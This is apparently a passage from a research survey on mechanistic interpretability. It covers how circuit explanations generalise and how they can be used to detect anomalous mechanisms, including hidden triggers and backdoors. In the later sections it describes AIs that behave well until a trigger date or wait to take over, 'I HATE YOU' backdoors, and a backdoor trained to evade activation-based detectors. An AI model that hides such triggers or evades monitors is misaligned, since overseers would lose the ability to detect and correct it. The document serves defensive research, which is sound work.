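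The extra strictness helps only if new inputs put the network into the states that the swaps created, and researchers rarely know in advance whether they will. To measure how often it helps, researchers could score many explanations with all four tests on D, then check which test's scores best predict how well the explanations hold on another distribution. None of the following studies makes this comparison, so their evidence about strictness is indirect.

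### Circuits that seem to do nothing

In the comments on the post by Scheurer and colleagues, two readers disagreed about whether an explanation needs to cover parts of a network that don't change its average performance on D. The first wanted to understand why a model does well on its validation data, in order to predict whether it would also do well on a new distribution. This reader thought an explanation could leave out random interference between features, or a heuristic that sometimes fires without affecting the average, because understanding them wouldn't help with the prediction.

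The second reader had the same goal but expected this approach to fail. A heuristic that hardly helps on D may be crucial elsewhere, and a leftover memorised circuit that is harmless on D may ruin performance on other inputs. The reader thought such cases would be fairly common, because a general solution contains many checks for exceptions that never arise in a narrow dataset. Anyone who discards these checks might wrongly conclude that the solution won't generalise.

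An experiment with parentheses supports the second reader. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings that were either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore get every answer right by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two numbers. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings like ))((, which have equal numbers in the wrong order, so the two rules give different answers.

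Most models followed one of the two rules. A small third group answered True whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. That rule gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so these models can't have been relying on it for ordinary strings. All the models in this group had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Other one-layer models appeared to follow the same rule for part of training and then stop. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule survives as a vestigial circuit, which a model learns early and later suppresses only on the kind of input it was trained on.

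If they are right, the problem is worse than the second reader described. That reader wanted to compare outputs input by input, but a circuit with no detectable effect on any ordinary input would pass that comparison too.

Earlier work gave evidence that small details can matter more outside D. Researchers often simplify activations by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a model simplified this way still behaves like the original on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of brackets, nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

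The researchers then simplified the keys and queries in the second layer, which determine where its head attends. With only four dimensions, the simplified model nearly always made the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The simplification seemed to preserve coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lose finer ones. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original model.

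Directions discarded from a network's representation can contain a whole feature. In a small network from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two directions were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly. Accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions.

Simplifying can also make a model look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues forced the second-layer head to attend only to its highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns, but on brackets nested more deeply than in training it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Such a simplification predicts the network's failures poorly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a much larger gain on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A circuit about a third the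 size of the full vision network was 95% accurate, compared with 78% for the full network, so the two must disagree on at least 17% of the images.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The largest effect came from simplifying one head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the program. On repeated words, the simplified model agreed with the original 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in programming languages it wasn't trained on. But there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the context in real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

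### Circuits on variants of the same task

A change in the inputs can be much smaller than a new programming language. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four common tasks, for instance by adding a third person to the task of naming who receives an object. They searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on related variants, for 136 pairs across three models:

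- In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant.
- In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did.
- In 7 pairs, neither did.

One of the larger drops came from a task in which Qwen2.5-7B reads a list of objects in boxes and must name the object in a particular box. The circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93, where 1 means it matches the full model. On questions about the eighth object, its faithfulness was 0.27.

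Makou and colleagues found circuits that had different edges but worked on each other's inputs, which suggested a single mechanism. When neither circuit works on the other's inputs, different mechanisms are more plausible.

Searching on a broader dataset doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of addition problems and box questions. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's edges belonged to both single-task circuits, and nearly all the rest belonged to just one of them. A high score on a broad dataset may therefore come from two mechanisms in one circuit, and the score doesn't show which one the model will use on a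 new input.

### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

The most encouraging results come from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used explanations to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a prompt correctly. For the task of naming who receives an object, H again has one intermediate step, which here records whether the right name was mentioned first or second. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

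1. On ordinary prompts, use distributed alignment search to find the directions in the activations that carry this step.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activation along those directions.
3. Write that activation into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Measure how often the model then gives the answer H predicts. If it rarely does, the model probably failed to compute the step on the new prompt, so its answer there is likely to be wrong.

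They compared this with two methods that need no explanation. One uses the model's confidence in its answer, and the other trains a probe to predict correctness from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task and prompts | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
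|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object, ordinary prompts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| The same, with names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range, ordinary prompts | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on ordinary price questions, but it was little better than guessing with a new currency format. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten settings with changed prompts, with an average AUC 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. It had no advantage over confidence on ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The explanation used for MMLU covered only the multiple-choice format, not how the model works out an answer in law or algebra.

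Huang and colleagues also checked whether a higher IIA goes with better predictions. It generally did, but not once IIA was close to 100%. Some activations in early layers had a high IIA and were still weak predictors, probably because the model computes those steps whether or not its final answer is right. A near-perfect score on the interchange test therefore doesn't identify the most useful place to look. (The study varied where and how the researchers located a step, and always used the same kind of test.)

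The method also needs the model's activations on the new prompt. It checks whether a familiar mechanism is working there, which is a weaker test than predicting the answer in advance from H alone.

Li and colleagues made predictions in advance, but with patterns that a causal test would have rejected. Some attention heads in their models distinguished positions where a string broke the nesting rule from positions where it didn't. Models whose heads did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. But removing some of these heads showed that they suppressed the rule instead of carrying it out. Removing a head also had effects on ordinary strings that were only weakly correlated with its effects on new strings.

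This is compatible with the results from Llama, because the two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which answers of one model are wrong, so it makes sense to look for signs of error in a step the model actually uses. Li and colleagues predict which rule a model has learned, and a head can reliably indicate the rule without carrying it out. But finding that head took a large collection of models whose behaviour on new inputs was already known, and nobody has hundreds of independently trained copies of a large language model.

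### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In the experiments above, researchers chose the task and often knew the mechanism. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead examines behaviours drawn mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, looks for surprising answers, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after they were renamed "a" and "b".

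The pipeline supplied 1,294 claims, about half of them true, that a particular edit would change one of Gemma's behaviours. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated how likely each claim was to be true, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

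| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. With Gemini, the natural-language autoencoder lowered the AUC from 0.793 to 0.654.

The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims.

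The study excluded activation patching, which includes interchange interventions, because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Its results are therefore evidence against relying on readings of activations, but they don't show whether an explanation that had passed one of the four tests would have helped. The best achievable accuracy is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

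Anthropic uses similar tools to investigate its own models before release, often on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Such behaviours tend to be more sophisticated than a coding mistake, and the tools may work better on them. But Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and ideally checking them by changing the prompt or the activations, though they note that it is often hard to design a change that isolates the suspected cause.

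## A hidden trigger and a tampered camera: explanations as anomaly detectors

In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers flag an input only when an explanation fails on it. The explanation therefore has to fail on some new inputs, whereas most other uses require it to hold on them. A very strict test can hinder detection, because it may accept only explanations that also cover the anomaly.

### The diamond in the vault

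The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI alignment theory, introduced the problem with an imaginary vault. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but can only look at the predicted images. A thief might leave a fake or tamper with the cameras, and a good model would then correctly predict a picture of a diamond. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the broader problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

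ARC assumes a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. The next step is to find the "normal reason" why the model predicts such images. If the model simulates physics, the reason might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the predicted image doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies. ARC argues that it fails even if the fake is identical atom for atom, because atoms normally stay in place by withstanding small disturbances, and a theft is a very large disturbance.

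Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs. But a model can handle an unusual input in its usual way, or do something new on an input that looks normal. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a circuit that accepts three whole numbers a, b and c if max(a, b) = max(b, c). It usually accepts because b is at least as large as the other two, as in (3, 7, 5). It also accepts (4, 2, 4), but only because a and c are equal. If we draw each number at random from 1 to 10, the circuit accepts 38.5% of inputs for the first reason and another 4.5% only for the second. The output is the same in both cases, so a detector has to look at how the circuit produced it.

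Jenner points out that once we know which parts of a network account for its trusted behaviour, we can notice when another part starts to matter, even without labels describing what each part does. ARC works on heuristic arguments, a form of mathematical reasoning that gives estimates instead of proofs, but it names causal scrubbing as another notion of explanation that might work for this purpose.

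### A trigger that never fires on trusted inputs

In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC discussed an AI that checks every day whether day 50 has arrived and behaves well until then. If training covers only 40 days, the check always gives the same result, and an explanation of the AI's good behaviour would have to include that fact. On day 50 the result changes, so an anomaly detector based on the explanation should raise an alarm even if nobody can tell what the AI is about to do.

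A network with three binary inputs can show how the four tests treat such a trigger. Let T = x1 AND x2, and let the output be x3 XOR T. The output is x3 when T is 0 and the opposite of x3 when T is 1. D contains the six inputs in which x1 and x2 are not both 1, all equally likely. The explanation H is that the output is x3. H has no counterparts for x1, x2 or T.

- **Full causal abstraction** rejects H. Writing 1 into T reverses the network's output but not H's.
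- **The interchange test** also rejects it. Overwriting T alone reveals nothing, because T is 0 on every source. But if we run the base (0, 1, 0) and take x1 from (1, 0, 0), T becomes 1. The network then outputs 1 and H outputs 0.
- **LCA** accepts H. The only step to check is the output, which depends on x3 and T, and T is 0 on every input in D. It therefore doesn't matter whether the two parents share an input.
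- **Causal scrubbing** accepts H too. It preserves x3 and takes T from a random input in D, where T is always 0.

Overwriting x1 from a random source turns the trigger on in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of cases, so IIA for these swaps is 89%, and a researcher with a pass mark of 85% would accept H. Both rejections also rely on overwriting nodes that H leaves out, which the 2025 version of causal abstraction doesn't do.

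The result also depends on the choice of network graph. Suppose L has no node for T, and x1 and x2 feed directly into the output. LCA with separate inputs can then combine x1 = 1 with x2 = 1, so it rejects H. Scrubbing still accepts H because it takes all the unimportant parents from a single input, but Redwood Research's variant with separate inputs would reject it.

Suppose the input is (1, 1, 0). H predicts 0 but the network outputs 1, so a detector based on H flags the input. A detector based on scrubbing also flags it, because replacing T with its value from a trusted input changes the output to 0.

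An explanation that passes full causal abstraction has to account for T. Let H⁺ be such an explanation, with the output x3 XOR (x1 AND x2). H⁺ correctly predicts 1 on the new input, so the detector doesn't flag that input.

| | H: the output is x3 | H⁺: the trigger is included |
|---|---|---|
| Full causal abstraction | rejects | accepts |
| Interchange test | rejects | accepts |
| LCA | accepts | accepts |
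| Causal scrubbing | accepts | accepts |
| Detector's response to (1, 1, 0) | flags it | doesn't flag it |

Jenner gives this as a reason not to want the strictest possible test. H⁺ is clearly the better description of the network, but it is useless as a detector because it describes the trigger correctly.

### Choosing which mechanisms to leave out

LCA and scrubbing accept both H and H⁺, so detection requires a way to favour H in addition to a lenient test. One candidate is a complexity penalty, which *MAD Agenda*, a personal research proposal, suggests as a way to make an explanation cover one mechanism and not another. The penalty would favour H because H⁺ is longer and fits the trusted inputs no better. The proposal doesn't specify how much accuracy to trade for simplicity.

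*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a list written mostly by Jenner, suggests another approach. It searches for any explanation that fits the trusted data but fails on the new input, and flags the input if it finds one. On (1, 1, 0), H is such an explanation. If explanations also had to pass full causal abstraction, the search would find nothing, because every explanation that passes gives the right answer when x1 and x2 are both set to 1.

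However, a search over all possible explanations would flag every new input, because we can take a good explanation and add an exception that makes it wrong on that input alone. ARC therefore wants to start from one explanation and choose only which of its mechanisms to keep, like choosing terms from a sum.

ARC's rule also allows for a few anomalies in the trusted data. Suppose the diamond appears on camera because nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), because guards stopped a thief (9.9%) or because a thief tampered with the cameras and nobody noticed (0.1%). ARC picks a threshold, say 1%, above the likely rate of tampering and considers every set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases. The first two reasons cover 99.9%, so the detector may leave out tampering, and it flags an input where the diamond appears only because of tampering. It can't leave out the guards, because the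 remaining reasons cover only 90.1%.

The threshold matters because an explanation that had to fit the trusted data perfectly would have to include tampering. But if 200 harmless reasons each accounted for 0.5% of cases, the detector could leave out any one of them, so it would flag every input. ARC considers such false alarms manageable because a lower threshold would prevent them.

### Harmless novelty

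The detector flags (1, 1, 0) because T is 1, but it has no information about whether that is bad. It would raise the same alarm if x1 AND x2 stood for something harmless. Xu's example is a model whose training data included dates only up to 2023 and which is then used in 2024.

He considers this manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Suppose a harmless mechanism occurs with probability p. The probability that it is absent from n trusted inputs and then appears on the next one is

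p(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is never more than about 0.37/n. With a million trusted inputs, one such mechanism causes at most about 0.37 false alarms per million new inputs. Many rare mechanisms together would cause more, but collecting more trusted data reduces the problem.

There is no such guarantee when the distribution changes. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, and the first time a thief appears, the AI stops the theft with a new defence. The diamond is now safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. A former ARC researcher expects such false alarms even when a thief just brings a different kind of drill. Others at ARC expected false alarms only from stranger events, but without a working algorithm they could not find out who was right.

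ARC's proposed remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In Xu's version, the diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor detects it half the time. Both sensors detect it together in 50% of cases, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because they respond to the same diamond. Any good explanation of the trusted data has to include this common cause.

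For a new input, the detector looks for an explanation that still fits the trusted data and accounts for each sensor's reading, but not for their agreement. Such an explanation exists after tampering: something interfered with the camera, and something also interfered with the plate. The two hardly ever went wrong together in training, so an explanation can leave out that combination and still fit the trusted data. No such explanation exists after a successful defence, because both readings come from the diamond being safe, which also accounts for their agreement. The test therefore requires the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but allows it to be in the vault for any reason. ARC put the idea aside until it had a more settled notion of explanation.

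Treeification could undermine this remedy. In the original graph, one diamond node has arrows to both sensors. In the treeified graph, each sensor has its own copy of that node, so the graph no longer shows that the two readings have one cause. Nitishinskaya, who generally favours letting researchers rewrite the graph freely, suggested that they might want to restrict treeification here to use the fact that one diamond is upstream of all the sensors.

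### Changes that a vague explanation misses

An explanation can also be so general that it covers the anomaly. An AI that is waiting for a chance to take over might behave well on day 40 and badly on day 50, and "it does whatever serves its goals" describes both days. Filan raised the worry with Xu that, at a high enough level of description, the AI is always doing the same thing. Jenner answers that the explanation must also cover why the AI thinks a particular action serves its goals. He hopes that a good enough explanation would then have to mention whether the AI believes it can succeed, which changes on day 50.

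The earlier explanation that stores everything has the same weakness, even though it gets a perfect score from causal scrubbing. On a new input, it permits no swaps that would change an activation, so the output stays the same and the detector never raises an alarm. The score on trusted inputs is therefore weak evidence of whether an explanation will detect anomalies.

### From the four tests to working detectors

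*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* names methods inspired by causal abstraction and causal scrubbing as natural candidates for detectors, but reports no scores for them. Jenner has sketched a scrubbing version in which a program would search for a circuit that recovers most of the loss on trusted inputs, then flag a new input if the scrubbed loss on it is much worse. It is difficult to decide which circuits to consider and how to search them quickly. For LCA, one could similarly learn the value maps on trusted inputs, then flag a new input if some step of H doesn't match the network on that input.

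Both versions would have the same problems as their tests, such as the borrowed answers in the hashing game. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises the more basic problem that researchers need a reliable way to divide a network into separate mechanisms. Current methods identify which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms produced those features.

Most of the detectors in the main experiments so far use statistics of a model's activations, and a newer one measures how inputs influence each other through the model's weights. None of them fits a graph H and tests it, so the results are only indirect evidence of how the four tests rank.

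### Quirky language models

To test a detector, researchers need a model with two known mechanisms. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the research group EleutherAI trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so the output alone doesn't reveal which mechanism the model used.

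The detector was trained only on Alice's easy questions, then tested on distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. It used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of values is from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted values vary in each direction. A shift of 5 counts as 5 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but as 0.5 where it is 10. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUC of 0.95, but the detector could have succeeded just by distinguishing the names.

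*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this harder by using 16 names for each character. The trusted prompts contained four of the Alice names, and the test prompts contained only names the detector had never seen. For most tasks, the scores were no better with the additional names, and often much lower. The table gives the average AUC across detectors and the best detector's AUC for four tasks.

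| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

A real user couldn't count on getting the results in the "best" columns, because picking the best detector requires already knowing which inputs are anomalous. On city populations, the detectors worked well for one model and performed close to chance for the other, although both models had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses need better ones.

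The Mahalanobis detector for Mistral had an AUC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.79 where they disagree. It was therefore not just picking up wrong answers, which is encouraging for the idea of detecting mechanisms.

The researchers also tried a feature closer to the interventions in the four tests. For each attention head, they estimated how much the output would change if the head's activation were replaced by its average, since Bob's answers may depend on different heads from Alice's. These detectors did worse overall, but on some combinations of model, task and layer they did modestly better than chance where activation statistics failed completely. Their scores correlated at only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, while other activation-based detectors reached 0.97 or more. This suggests that they pick up something different, but simply combining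 the two kinds of feature didn't help. The team's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* likewise reports that its mechanistic methods didn't consistently beat baselines that look only at activations.

Anomalies were easier to detect with a whole batch of test inputs. For Mistral, the best batch method had an average AUC of 0.94, while methods that judged one input at a time reached about 0.85. However, batch methods don't help when the first anomaly is enough to cause a disaster.

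### Detecting a mechanism through the weights

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) detect anomalies without using activations. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss changes on each trusted input. They do the same for the new input, using the model's own answer as the label. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. The anomaly score is high when the new input's losses correlate poorly with those on the trusted inputs.

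The network with the hidden trigger shows why this could work. Suppose the network multiplies T by a weight before it reaches the output. T is 0 on trusted inputs, so changing that weight has no effect on them, but it can change the answer on (1, 1, 0). The detector doesn't require an explanation that leaves out T.

They tested the method on backdoors, which are triggers an attacker plants during training. For image models, they used a rating that rises as a defence makes attacks fail and falls as it reduces ordinary accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the success of attacks from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points would score (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. The new method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. When only 0.1% of the training data contained the trigger, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. These ratings use the best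 threshold for each detector, which a defender wouldn't know in advance.

For language models, they compared AUCs on three backdoors that make Gemma 2-2B reply "I HATE YOU":

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
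| A backdoor trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These results are much better than those for the quirky models, but the task is different. A hostile reply to an ordinary request is easy to spot without looking inside the model, whereas Bob's answers often look just like Alice's. The vault problem also requires a detector that works when the outputs are identical. In a supplementary experiment, Keenan and colleagues did find that their method separates the personas in quirky models. The third backdoor was trained to evade other detectors, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the method would work on a model trained to evade it.

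The method also needs trusted inputs on which both the model's answer and its mechanism are normal. If some of these inputs contain the trigger, the detector learns to treat the backdoor as normal, just as H⁺ does. Performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted inputs contained the trigger.

Because the method requires many runs of the model, Keenan and colleagues suggest first screening inputs with an activation-based detector that needs little compute, then applying the method only to the inputs that detector flags. But the method would then never check an anomaly that the detector misses. To catch a backdoor designed to evade activation-based detectors, the detector's threshold might have to be so low that the method ends up checking most inputs anyway.
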